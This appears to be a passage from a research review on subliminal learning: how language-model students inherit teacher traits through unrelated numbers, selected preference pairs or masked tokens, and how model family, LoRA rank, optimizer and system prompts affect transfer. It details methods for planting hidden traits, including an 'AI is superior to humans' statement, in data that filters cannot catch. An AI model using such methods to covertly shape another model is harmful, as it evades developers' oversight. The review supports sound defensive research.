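The guarantee does not hold when the student and teacher start from different weights. Most of the gap between their outputs then reflects their different starts, and the student's slopes differ from the teacher's. Suppose such a student has slope (−1, 2) on the same output and is also 0.1 below the teacher. The same step moves it by (−0.05, 0.10), and the inner product with Δ is −0.005.

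The proof also doesn't cover the most common experiment, in which a system prompt makes the teacher express a love of owls. The teacher has exactly the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero. Explaining those results requires looking at how the prompt changes the model's activations.

### Tests on a digit classifier

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether training keeps moving the student toward the teacher after the first step. They used a small network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

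Across 100 runs, the students classified about 55 percent of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the imitation loss with the gradient that would have improved digit recognition. The two pointed in partly the same direction on 78 percent of steps, but the average cosine between them was only 0.0075, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.6 degrees. That is still more alignment than chance would suggest, since two random directions in the space of the network's roughly 270,000 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative.

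The researchers removed this slight alignment to test whether it mattered. Whenever the two gradients were aligned, the researchers subtracted the part of the imitation step that pointed toward better digit recognition. The students matched the teacher's meaningless outputs as well as before, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.14 percent. A weaker intervention, which held the students' outputs close to the original model's early in training, temporarily reduced the alignment and left accuracy at 49 percent.

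This is strong evidence that a weak, persistent pull causes the transfer in this network. But the network is tiny, and the transfer involves a capability rather than a trait. Removing the aligned part also required labeled digits, so a developer would have to know the trait in advance to do the same.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, worked out which conditions make the pull strong. Their network computes a set of shared features and then two sets of outputs from them, the digit scores through a matrix W_z and the meaningless outputs through a matrix W_h. Let K measure how similarly the features respond to weight changes on a digit image and on a noise image (a quantity known as a kernel), and let d be the direction in which the teacher's training pushed its digit scores. After one step by each model, the student's digit scores change by about

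η η_T M Mᵀ d, where M = W_z K W_hᵀ

and η_T is the teacher's step size. The inner product of this change with d is η η_T |Mᵀd|², another square. So the student's scores move toward the right answer, or at least not away from it, although the student never sees a label.

The formula also predicts that transfer fails if any part of M is too small, which can be tested. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75 percent accuracy, while those with different starting weights reached 9.5 percent, no better than guessing. Training only the shared layers gave 73 percent, while training only the layer for the meaningless outputs left accuracy at the untrained level. Adding meaningless outputs helped until there were five to ten of them. Random noise worked better as input than real digit images, which the researchers attribute to noise activating more of the network's features.

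Over many steps, the formula gains two more terms, one from the drift of the slopes and one from the teacher's training on other images. Li and colleagues argue that both behave like noise and average out. They did not prove this, but it is consistent with the pull they observed, which was noisy but stayed positive.

Their extension to language models is less convincing. Qwen students of a cat-loving teacher named the cat in 91 percent of answers after training on numbers, 63 percent after training on answers to gibberish prompts and 34 percent after training on answers to medical questions. The researchers suggest that less constrained inputs probe more of the model. If so, gibberish should have worked at least as well as numbers. In the September reproduction, shorter numbers, which leave less room for variety, also usually carried preferences more strongly. In another experiment, students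 that matched the teacher's activations on only two to five of 3,584 dimensions still named the cat in 50 to 63 percent of answers.

Even in small networks, a student that starts from the same network as its teacher does not always pick up the teacher's traits. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared quantum networks with ordinary ones. They trained each network to recognize digits and clothing, then trained a teacher from it to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the clean network and was trained only to match the teacher's digit scores on digit images. The quantum network picked up 95 percent of the teacher's confusion. A very narrow ordinary network picked up about 41 percent, wider ones picked up less, and convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, picked up almost none.

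Zhang and Chen conclude that transfer depends on how far the teacher has moved and on how much of the relevant movement shows in the outputs the student matches. In a separate test with meaningless outputs, transfer grew and then declined as the teacher moved further, presumably because the approximations behind the theorem hold only for small movements.

### Entangled and divergence tokens

One early proposal for language models was that particular numbers and animals are linked. A model scores many thousands of tokens using a final activation with only a few thousand dimensions, so tokens have to share directions, and raising one token's score can raise an unrelated token's score. Zur, Ying and colleagues (2025) called such pairs entangled. For example, if "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher that favors owls would write "087" slightly more often, and training on "087" would make the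 student slightly more likely to write "owl". As evidence, they showed that certain numbers raise the scores of certain animals and vice versa.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) then removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and the student model still acquired the teacher's preferences. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the same team also showed that transfer doesn't depend on random sampling, which can introduce a teacher's less likely choices into its text. So entanglement may contribute in some cases, but transfer doesn't require it.

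Blank and colleagues further object that if training only strengthened the link between numbers and the word "cat", students should also say "cat" when asked for their least favorite animal, but they never do. That objection may not hold for every model, because in the image study, students of cat-hating teachers named the cat as an animal they loved almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers did.

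Schrodi and colleagues explained the transfer differently, using divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens. After "412, 5", for instance, a cat-loving teacher might favor a 3 where an owl-loving teacher favors a 7. At most other positions, all the teachers would choose the same token. They found that the student learns the trait mostly from a small fraction of the tokens.

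This narrows down where the signal is in the data. But Blank and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain how a 3 in place of a 7 makes a student like cats, why some traits don't pass, or why the teacher and student must be the same model. Finding these positions also requires other teachers to compare with, and a developer who has only one teacher and doesn't know its trait has no obvious set of others to use.

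### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues propose that a system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to apply the same vector to itself. They define two vectors, both averaged over the prompts used to generate training data:

v_teacher = average of [h_original(trait prompt + x) − h_original(neutral prompt + x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt + x) − h_original(neutral prompt + x)]

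Here x is a request for numbers and h is the model's activation just before its answer begins. The first vector is the shift that the instruction to love cats causes in the original model's activation. The second is the shift that fine-tuning causes in the student's activation, without that instruction in the prompt. During training, the student's shift pointed increasingly toward v_teacher. A control student's shift stayed nearly unrelated to v_teacher, with a cosine of about 0.1.

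Similar directions could still be a side effect, so the researchers added and removed each vector:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the teacher's vector enough? | Add it to the original model, with no trait prompt, and train a student on the numbers | The student acquires the preference |
| Is the teacher's vector needed? | Remove it from a teacher that still has the trait prompt | The student acquires almost none of the preference |
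| Is the student's vector enough? | Add it to the original model without any fine-tuning | The model names the animal much more often, but less often than the student does |
| Is the student's vector needed? | Reset the student to the original model's value along that direction | More than half of the effect disappears |

The results were similar when the teacher wrote code or paraphrases, and when fine-tuning rather than a prompt had given it the preference.

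This account explains how unrelated data can carry a trait. A vector for loving cats changes what the model writes about animals, but it also arbitrarily changes which numbers the model tends to generate. Those numbers remain after filtering removes any text about animals. The student can predict them better by learning the vector, which also changes what the student writes about animals. The vector's effects on numbers differ between models, which may be why a student with a different base model usually doesn't learn the trait.

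Blank and colleagues found that students learn even random vectors this way, but these vectors give them no recognizable trait. A trait appears only when the vector produces it in the original model. Suitable vectors can pass on whole styles. After training on numbers from a teacher with a pirate prompt, a student asked about itself answered that it was Captain Jack of the Black Pearl. Students of a haiku-loving teacher answered open questions in haiku.

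The account also predicts which preferences should transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how often the original Qwen model named the animal when steered with that animal's vector, and how often a student model named it after training on numbers. The two rates were correlated (ρ = 0.752). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name those animals, and none of the four preferences transferred. The peacock vector was strong, but the preference did not transfer after two passes over the data. It did after ten.

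With only 16 animals, the correlation is imprecise, and by the usual approximation its true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The result is still useful because a developer can measure a vector's effect without training a student.

A sizable part of the effect remains unexplained. In Qwen, steering with the student's vector didn't fully reproduce the preference for cats, and removing the vector didn't fully eliminate it. Adding the teacher's vector at one position in the original model made the cat-loving teacher's numbers easier to predict, but the improvement was only 32 percent of what the prompt gave. The prompt therefore affects the numbers in ways that this vector doesn't capture, some of which may have nothing to do with cats.

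The digit classifier appears to work differently. When Blank and colleagues let its student change only the constants that each layer adds to its activations, which is roughly what learning a steering vector would require, the student's accuracy stayed near 10 percent. They do not explain this case, so the theorem and the steering account currently cover different experiments.

Hadley and Gultepe challenge the account for prompted teachers, the case it was meant to explain. They compared students of teachers given a cat prompt with students of teachers steered with a cat vector. Students of steered teachers reproduced the vector closely, even at the layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of prompted teachers came to favor cats at least as much, but their activations showed little sign of the vector. The researchers then froze the model and trained only a single added vector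 on each set of numbers. This worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on the steered teachers' numbers but failed on the prompted teachers' numbers.

Part of the conflict may come from how the vectors were measured. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues built theirs from a model about to write numbers under a cat-loving prompt. A student could learn the second kind of vector without matching the first. That wouldn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they trained a vector directly, since that test doesn't depend on choosing a vector in advance. But they trained it at one layer of Gemma 2B or Llama 3.1, while Blank and colleagues often added their student vector at every layer, mostly in Qwen. Nobody has run both tests on the same students.

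A result from Nief and colleagues is also hard to explain by one fixed vector. Qwen students trained under the default system prompt, which names Qwen and its developer, often lost much or all of their new preference when tested with a different system prompt or none. A constant shift should persist when the system prompt changes. These students seem to have learned something that depends at least partly on context, so an evaluator who tests under only one system prompt could miss an inherited trait.

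### Random connections in the weights

In August 2026, Hadley and Gultepe offered their own explanation of how the prompt affects the teacher's numbers. The effect could be meaningful, as when a cat-loving model writes more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Or it could come from accidental connections in the weights, caused by random initialization or by packing many concepts into limited space. In that case, the teacher acts like a random network that maps each prompt to an arbitrary but consistent shift in the numbers.

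Researchers tested whether the connections between traits and unrelated data are meaningful or accidental by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken the transfer if the connections are meaningful, because it would obscure them, but strengthen it if they are accidental, because it would create more of them. Across ten random seeds, adding noise made the change in animal preferences 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

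The account fits several earlier observations. A student with different weights has different accidental connections, so training on the numbers doesn't give it the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling a teacher's numbers destroys the signal, as expected if the signal depends on arbitrary details. Arbitrary connections might also explain why the effect varies so much from animal to animal.

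However, Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that the experiment shows sensitivity to noise and doesn't prove that accidental connections carry the trait in an ordinary model. They tested two models and usually eight animals, and they didn't test adding noise to the teacher alone or to only some layers. They also measured change relative to the noisy original rather than a control student, so they can't rule out that noisy models change more under any fine-tuning.

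Results also differ a lot between research groups. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students named their prompted teacher's animal almost every time, while Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in the same Llama model. For cats in the same Qwen model, three groups report averages of 39, 68 and 91 percent. Much of this variation presumably comes from the training settings, which the next section covers.

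### Teachers that strengthen other traits

Zhao and Zhong (October 2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that a teacher that loves emerald can make its student like green, and that the student's preference for green can increase more than its preference for emerald. There would be no particular reason to expect this if the mapping from prompts to numbers were entirely arbitrary.

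They trained a student for each of 30 teacher traits in a category, such as colors, and measured what happened to all 30 possible answers. Each entry in the resulting 30-by-30 transfer matrix is

SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [p_after(z′) / p_before(z′)]

where z is the teacher's trait and z′ is the student's answer. The diagonal holds the usual test, in which both are the same. The researchers built 30 of these matrices using colors, animals and cities, five models from four families, and data that included numbers, code and solutions to mathematics problems. In all 30, traits from the same group, such as colors of similar hue, raised one another more than traits from different groups did.

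The teacher's own trait gained the most in 222 of 900 cases, and some other trait gained more in the remaining 678. Each teacher's trait was one of 30 possible answers, so it would have come first in about 30 cases if all the answers were equally likely to gain the most. The teacher's trait therefore has a clear advantage, but a test that measures only that trait will often miss the largest change. The measure of gain also favors rare answers, because a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent counts for more than a rise from 20 to 60 percent. Zhao and Zhong report that the pattern persists when they rank answers by final probability instead.

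Similar traits seem to rise together at first and then compete. When the teacher loved vermilion, the student's probabilities for four red shades had risen by similar amounts by step 50. By the end of training, red had gained 10.9 natural-log units over a control student and scarlet 6.2, but vermilion had gained only 0.16, or about 17 percent in probability. Many early changes had little to do with the teacher's trait. For example, blue, the original model's usual answer, became less likely under 29 of the 30 color teachers.

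Results were less predictable when a teacher's two favorite colors had opposing effects on the model's activations. In 58 percent of these pairs, one color rose above the control and the other fell below it, compared with 22 percent of pairs with similar effects. Likewise, in the two-weight example, a trait rose in the teacher and fell in the student.

The matrices also allow a comparison of the rival explanations. Zhao and Zhong calculated how well several measures, taken before training a student, predicted the pattern of transfer in Qwen:

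| Measure | Correlation with the transfer matrix |
|---|---|
| How much the teacher's prompt vector raises each answer in the original model | 0.35 to 0.81 |
| How similarly two trait prompts shift the probabilities of the numbers or other items the teacher writes | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Three measures based on entangled tokens | −0.13 to 0.44 |

The measures based on entangled tokens did worst with numbers. Qwen splits a two-digit number into two tokens, which leaves little opportunity for a direct link between one number token and one color. These measures improved somewhat when the teacher wrote arbitrary single tokens instead of numbers.

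The first row supports the steering account, although a correlation doesn't show that the vector causes the transfer. The second row is hard to reconcile with a completely random mapping, since similar traits shifted the numbers in similar ways. Accidental connections may still determine which numbers a given activation makes more likely. Emerald and green start from similar activations, so even an arbitrary mapping could give them similar numbers, as long as small differences in activation lead to only small differences in the numbers. That would combine the two accounts, but nobody has tested this directly.

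### Traits from selected data

A student model can also acquire a trait without a teacher that has it. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with an ordinary preference dataset, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They only chose which examples to keep, without changing any of the answers.

The choice depends on a score that they compute with a model that receives a trait prompt s, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish:

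score = [log p(better | s) − log p(worse | s)] − [log p(better) − log p(worse)]

Suppose the two answers in an English pair have log-probabilities of −40 and −42 without the instruction, a difference of 2. With the instruction, the log-probabilities fall to −55 and −58, a difference of 3. The difference grows by 1, so the pair scores +1, and training on it pushes the student slightly toward the behavior the instruction produces. Aden-Ali and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pairs and fine-tuned a student on them without the instruction. The student answered in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. The method also produced animal preferences and the persona of an evil ruler. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on pairs selected this way strengthens the target trait more than training on a random subset.

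In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, notes on a lecture by the co-author Abhishek Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) explain that the theory treats each instruction and each prompt-answer pair as a vector of perhaps 10,000 dimensions. The inner product of the two vectors approximates the log-probability of the answer. Almost any pair therefore has a slight positive or negative correlation with almost any trait.

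Rough arithmetic shows why slight correlations are enough. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a correlation of about 0.01. If 10,000 examples, each a vector of length 1, are selected because they lean toward Spanish by that much, they add up to 100 units in that direction. In any other direction, the random leanings mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. A reader who examined the examples one at a time would find nothing about Spanish in any of them.

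The theory assumes that fine-tuning mostly moves the model relative to these vectors without changing them, and that different models share roughly the same vectors. The second assumption would explain why selected data, unlike a teacher's numbers, affects students from other model families. Both assumptions are simplifications. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the method to work less well on ordinary supervised data, which is often less varied and may already push strongly toward some other behavior. Syla and Li suggest that such data draws out tendencies the student already has, rather than teaching it something new.

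Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, went further in November and removed the model from the writing altogether. A short Python program drew random numbers from 0 to 999, and the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B to continue lists with them. They then estimated, for each number in the data, whether training on it pushed the model toward or away from naming the elephant as its favorite animal. Finally, they trained a fresh copy on the same lists but masked some of the numbers, so that the student still read them but received no training to predict them. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the elephant, averaged over five runs:

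| Share of numbers masked | Masking those that push away from elephants | Masking those that push toward elephants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 1 |
| 27% | 80 | About 0 |
| 50% | 92 | About 0 |

The original model named the elephant 17 percent of the time, and masking numbers at random left the rate at 18 to 21 percent. With 27 percent of the numbers masked, the rate for cats rose from 2 to 54 percent, while the rate for polar bears barely changed. In a complete set of random numbers, those that push the model toward elephants and those that push it away apparently cancel out, until one group is masked.

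The effect also didn't depend on a few special numbers. When the researchers ranked the numbers by their estimated effect and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from one end to the other. In the divergence token account, by contrast, a small fraction of the data causes most of the effect. The two findings can both be true, because no teacher wrote the numbers used here. Single tokens still seem to matter, because the method works best on models that read a multi-digit number as one token.

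Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary and say they don't know why it works. The most effective numbers differ between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with a different random seed or data order. Estimates from the untrained model were also much less effective, raising the elephant rate to only about 25 to 28 percent.

The two studies mean that a developer who filters training data can introduce a trait by deleting examples, even when every remaining example is harmless. However, both teams chose their data with a specific trait in mind, and random masking had almost no effect. An ordinary quality filter would cause the same problem only if the examples it removed happened to correlate with a trait, and neither study measured how often that happens.

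## Choosing the teacher and the training settings

A developer who can't recognize a trait in the training data might still try to block it by choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's or by changing how the student trains. Early experiments suggested both would work. Later ones found exceptions, though many of these involved very small models or teachers with unusually strong traits.

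### Early failures between different models

In the experiments with GPT-4.1's numbers and with Nemotron, a trait failed to pass to a student from another model family. Blank and colleagues found the same when they ran the number experiment in both directions between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the animal:

| Animal | Original Qwen | Qwen trained on OLMo's numbers | Original OLMo | OLMo trained on Qwen's numbers |
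|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Dog | 10.1 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Tiger | 8.4 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 6.2 |

The only rise of more than a point was for dogs in OLMo. This rise is hard to interpret because the comparison is with the original models rather than with control students.

Models of different sizes from one family gave a similar result. After training on numbers generated by a Qwen2.5-7B model that favored cats, another copy of the 7B model named cats 65.7 percentage points more often. For Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, the change was between −3.7 and +0.7 points.

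Blank and colleagues tested their explanation that a steering vector's effects on numbers are specific to each model. Adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, so an OLMo student trained on Qwen's numbers would have no reason to learn those vectors. But OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think share a base model, and each model's vectors helped predict the other's numbers. A developer should therefore treat two products built on one base model as the same family, even if they behave very differently.

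### Varying one part of pretraining at a time

Two model families differ in many ways, so these failures don't show which difference matters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated several of these differences using small base models. Most were versions of Pythia-160M that other researchers had pretrained with different random initial weights or with the same data in a different order. The rest were mainly one-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on different collections of text.

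"Initial weights" here means the random numbers from which pretraining starts. The theorem about shared weights applies at a later stage, when a developer makes both the teacher and the student from the same finished base model. Two pretraining runs that start from the same random numbers can still produce quite different models, and the theorem doesn't cover a teacher made from one and a student made from the other.

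Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers adapted the usual experiment. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Each student trained on 10,000 of these lists. The researchers then measured the exact probability the student gave to the animal's name on 50 new sentences. Control students trained with the same settings on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had not been fine-tuned to prefer an animal.

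For most pairs of models, the team trained students from ten teachers under 30 to 56 combinations of settings. It counted a student as a success only if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student for that pair did:

| Teacher's and student's base models | Successful students, % | Median gain among successes, points | Largest gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97 | 35.3 | 98.9 |
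| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86 | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different text | 37 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different initial weights, same text | 48 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
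| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Tang and colleagues tested whether luck could explain these counts by repeatedly shuffling which run counted as the control in each group of runs with the same settings. For Pythia models with different initial weights and the same data order, 957 of 6,000 students succeeded, whereas 95 percent of the shuffles gave 264 or fewer successes. Every row of the table passed this test, although some individual pairs and animals did not. Transfer therefore doesn't require the same initial weights, data order, training text, size or architecture.

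Sharing the exact base model still matters a lot. The gains in the table cover only successful students, so they overstate the typical result with a different base model. Across all runs with dogs, students of a same-model teacher gained on average about 45 points more than students whose base model differed from the teacher's in both initial weights and data order. The original Pythia-160M models gave each target animal a probability of about 0.1 to 1.2 percent, so a gain of 0.8 points can double a preference and still be too small for a user to notice.

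Sharing initial weights increased transfer between Pythia models but had no detectable effect in OLMo. The effect was hard to study because Pythia models released as having different initial weights had been reset to the original model's weights by the first saved training step. The researchers pretrained replacements, and they also retrained the original with the same initial weights, data order and version of the training software. Transfer between this copy and the original was still only about as strong as between models with different data orders. Small numerical differences, perhaps from using 8 graphics cards instead of 32, had apparently made the copy different enough from the original to reduce transfer.

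There are two reasons for caution about the Pythia results. First, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training on numbers, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The training did little such damage in OLMo. Second, the teachers' data was visibly unusual. Training to complete a sentence with one word had made the teachers stop early, and the median dog teacher wrote only 1.9 numbers per list, compared with 12.8 for the original model. Control students therefore trained on much longer lists than the other students.

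But list length alone can't explain the results. In the cross-model cases with enough transfer to check, the student's preference rose only for the teacher's animal. The researchers also built artificial lists of about ten numbers. They drew each number independently, according to how often the teacher began a list with it. When teacher and student shared a base model, these lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. In five of six tests, reassigning the same frequencies to different numbers left almost no effect.

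In larger chat models, by contrast, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the transfer, even though each number still appeared just as often. The signal from small base models may be cruder, which might also make it easier for a different model to pick up.

### Training on the teacher's probabilities

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation. They gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how popular bears are. They trained the control students' teachers on similar documents that don't mention animals. The students wrote continuations of ordinary text, and a filter removed any continuation that mentioned an animal.

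Among ten versions of Pythia-160M, every student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than its control did, and sharing a base model with the teacher made no consistent difference. A preference for bears also passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs that differed in size or family, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Training on a few hundred distinct texts, each reused many times, produced about 90 percent as much transfer as training on 20,000 texts.

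A different base model therefore offers much less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, but much of the transfer may be plain imitation. The training text never mentioned bears, yet the teacher gave the word "bear" some probability at each position, and the loss pushed the student to match it. Filtering the text can't block a trait that the student learns this way. When the researchers trained on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded 43 spellings of animal names, transfer fell sharply between copies of Pythia-160M and almost disappeared from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

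### When teacher and student change places

Which of two models is the teacher can matter as much as which two models are paired. In on-policy distillation, Pythia-160M passed the bear preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them. In 13 of the 30 pairs of different models, the student picked up more of the preference from the teacher built on a different base model than from one built on its own. In 5 of those 13, that teacher had a weaker bear preference than the one built on the student's base model.

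The results of training on numbers also sometimes differed by direction. An OLMo model pretrained on one collection of text passed a preference to a model pretrained on another, but the reverse transfer was not statistically significant. When Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M were trained on each other's numbers, the average gain did not differ significantly between the two directions, so there is no general rule that small models teach large ones better.

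To look for a cause, Tang and colleagues used checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. They trained students between all pairs of 13 checkpoints and found that transfer from checkpoint i to checkpoint j is roughly

transfer(i, j) ≈ s_i × r_j

where s_i measures how well the first checkpoint sends a preference and r_j how well the second receives one. With a correction for how close the checkpoints are in training, this product explained 95 to 98 percent of the variation in their Pythia experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has s = 0.8 and r = 0.2, while model B has s = 0.3 and r = 0.9. Transfer from A to B is then 0.72, and transfer from B to A is 0.06.

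The abilities to send and receive traits develop at different times. With on-policy distillation, a Pythia checkpoint from step 2,000 could teach later checkpoints but learned almost nothing from them. The researchers suggest that this separation may also explain the lopsided results between different models. A developer who tests a teacher only on a copy of itself could therefore underestimate what it would pass to another student, because the copy may be poor at receiving traits.

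How strongly a teacher shows a trait is a useful first estimate of what it will pass on. Among 102 Pythia teachers with a preference for dogs, it explained about 74 percent of the variation in the students' rankings. Adding Blank and colleagues' measure, the effect of the teacher's steering vector, explained only 0.3 percentage points more. Because all of these teachers preferred dogs, the result doesn't refute Blank and colleagues' finding that the measure predicts which animals will transfer.

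The estimate can also mislead. In the on-policy experiments, putting the praise of bears at the start of each document instead of the end left the teachers' preference for bears about the same but substantially reduced its transfer to students. Writing the praise in the first person strengthened the teachers' preference but also reduced transfer. These comparisons show that such details matter, but they used only one animal and one small model, so they don't establish a general rule about which wording is safer.

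### LoRA rank and full fine-tuning

Changing how the student trains also seemed like a way to block a trait. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on 10,000 lists of numbers at different LoRA ranks and found that transfer rose with rank and then fell. When the trait was a preference for wolves, the student named wolves in 1.0 percent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The original model named them in 8.9 percent. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, so the researchers called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA.

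Blank and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Full fine-tuning did not raise the preference above the original model's level in any of the three.

Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*, found that both patterns depend on other settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which scales each training step, at every rank. Under their way of scaling LoRA updates, lower ranks need a higher learning rate. Feng reproduced the rise and fall with their learning rate, then chose the best rate for each rank, excluding students that no longer wrote coherently. Low-rank students now picked up the preference well, but students trained at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning still failed to at every learning rate.

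The remaining obstacle was the amount of data. With 250,000 lists, models trained at every LoRA rank acquired the preference, and full fine-tuning approached the same level when Feng increased the data to a million lists. Extra training on the same lists helped less than adding new ones. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists worked less well than two passes over 25,800. Feng suggests that new lists contain new divergence tokens, which narrow down the teacher's trait as repeated lists can't. Feng acknowledges that this doesn't explain why low ranks need so much less data.

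If a trait fails to transfer with 10,000 examples, that therefore gives little assurance to developers who train on millions, like the Olmo 3 team. The comparison is limited because Feng's data all came from a teacher with one strong preference, whereas a production dataset mixes several teachers and many kinds of task.

The effect of rank can reverse. Feng trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on pairs of better and worse answers that a scoring method had selected for a hidden love of owls. Models trained at higher ranks mentioned owls more often in short stories and in answers to everyday questions, though the trend did not hold when Feng asked for their favorite animal. Developers therefore can't block traits in general by choosing a high or low rank.

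### Adam and plain gradient descent

The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights. Plain gradient descent, usually abbreviated SGD, changes weight i by

−η g_i

where g_i is the gradient for that weight and η is the learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, changes it by about

−η m_i / √v_i

where m_i is a running average of the gradient and v_i a running average of its square. If two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.01, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about η.

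In Blank and colleagues' experiments, students trained with Adam acquired the preference in all three models, but students trained with SGD did not, even when the researchers adjusted the learning rate until both methods reached a similar loss. The researchers traced the failure to a small share of the LoRA weights, whose very large gradients outweighed the weak pull toward the teacher's steering vector. When they froze those weights and gave the rest a common scale, SGD transferred the preference too.

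Other groups got plain SGD to work without such changes. Tang and colleagues used LoRA to train Pythia-160M students on data from teachers that preferred dogs or lions. SGD passed on the preference at least as strongly as AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but its best learning rate was several hundred times higher than AdamW's. Nief and colleagues also reported success with tuned SGD, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it with the same settings.

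In the Pythia experiments with full fine-tuning, students trained with AdamW did not pick up the preference at any of eight learning rates, but students trained with SGD did, though more weakly than with LoRA. In these optimizer tests, including those with LoRA, the students that picked up the preference also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss rose by roughly 1 to 4 natural-log units, which means that the average probability they gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 3 to 55. Few developers would accept a model with that much damage, so the tests show that neither LoRA nor Adam is strictly necessary for transfer, but they reveal little about a normal training run.

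Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) provide better evidence from chat models in *Subliminal Steering*. They trained a steering vector to make the teacher produce a chosen answer and applied it as strongly as they could while the teacher still wrote valid numbers. Their students were Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini. Animal preferences transferred both with full fine-tuning under Adam and with LoRA under tuned SGD. When they used an ordinary system prompt instead of the vector, only Qwen showed meaningful transfer.

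When the trait to be passed on was a whole statement, such as "AI is superior to humans", students gave the statement a higher probability after training. The probability remained low, so this is weaker evidence of a change that users would see.

### System prompts and sampling temperature

The finding that a student can lose its preference under a different system prompt comes from a comparison of three prompts. One names Qwen, one names ChatGPT and one is empty. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under each prompt and tested each student under all three. These are the percentages of answers that named a wolf at rank 32:

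| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

Under an empty prompt, the Qwen-trained student named wolves 12.9 percent of the time, close to the original model's 8.9 percent. Its rate of 19.9 percent under the ChatGPT prompt may also have little to do with the teacher, because the student trained with an empty prompt scored nearly the same under that prompt. Under the Qwen prompt, the ChatGPT-trained student named wolves less often than the original model.

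The researchers switched the LoRA update on and off at individual tokens of the prompt to locate the preference. Students of cat and eagle teachers kept most of their new preference when the update was active only at the word "Qwen", and lost nearly all of it when the update was active everywhere else. The important changes were in the early layers, where the name seems to act as a cue for the preference.

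Other names can serve as the cue. Changing "Qwen" to "Claude" in both training and testing raised the best result for wolves to 75.8 percent, while a gibberish prompt gave at most 10.8 percent. When the system prompt was empty, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's served as the cue, and training without those markers removed the effect.

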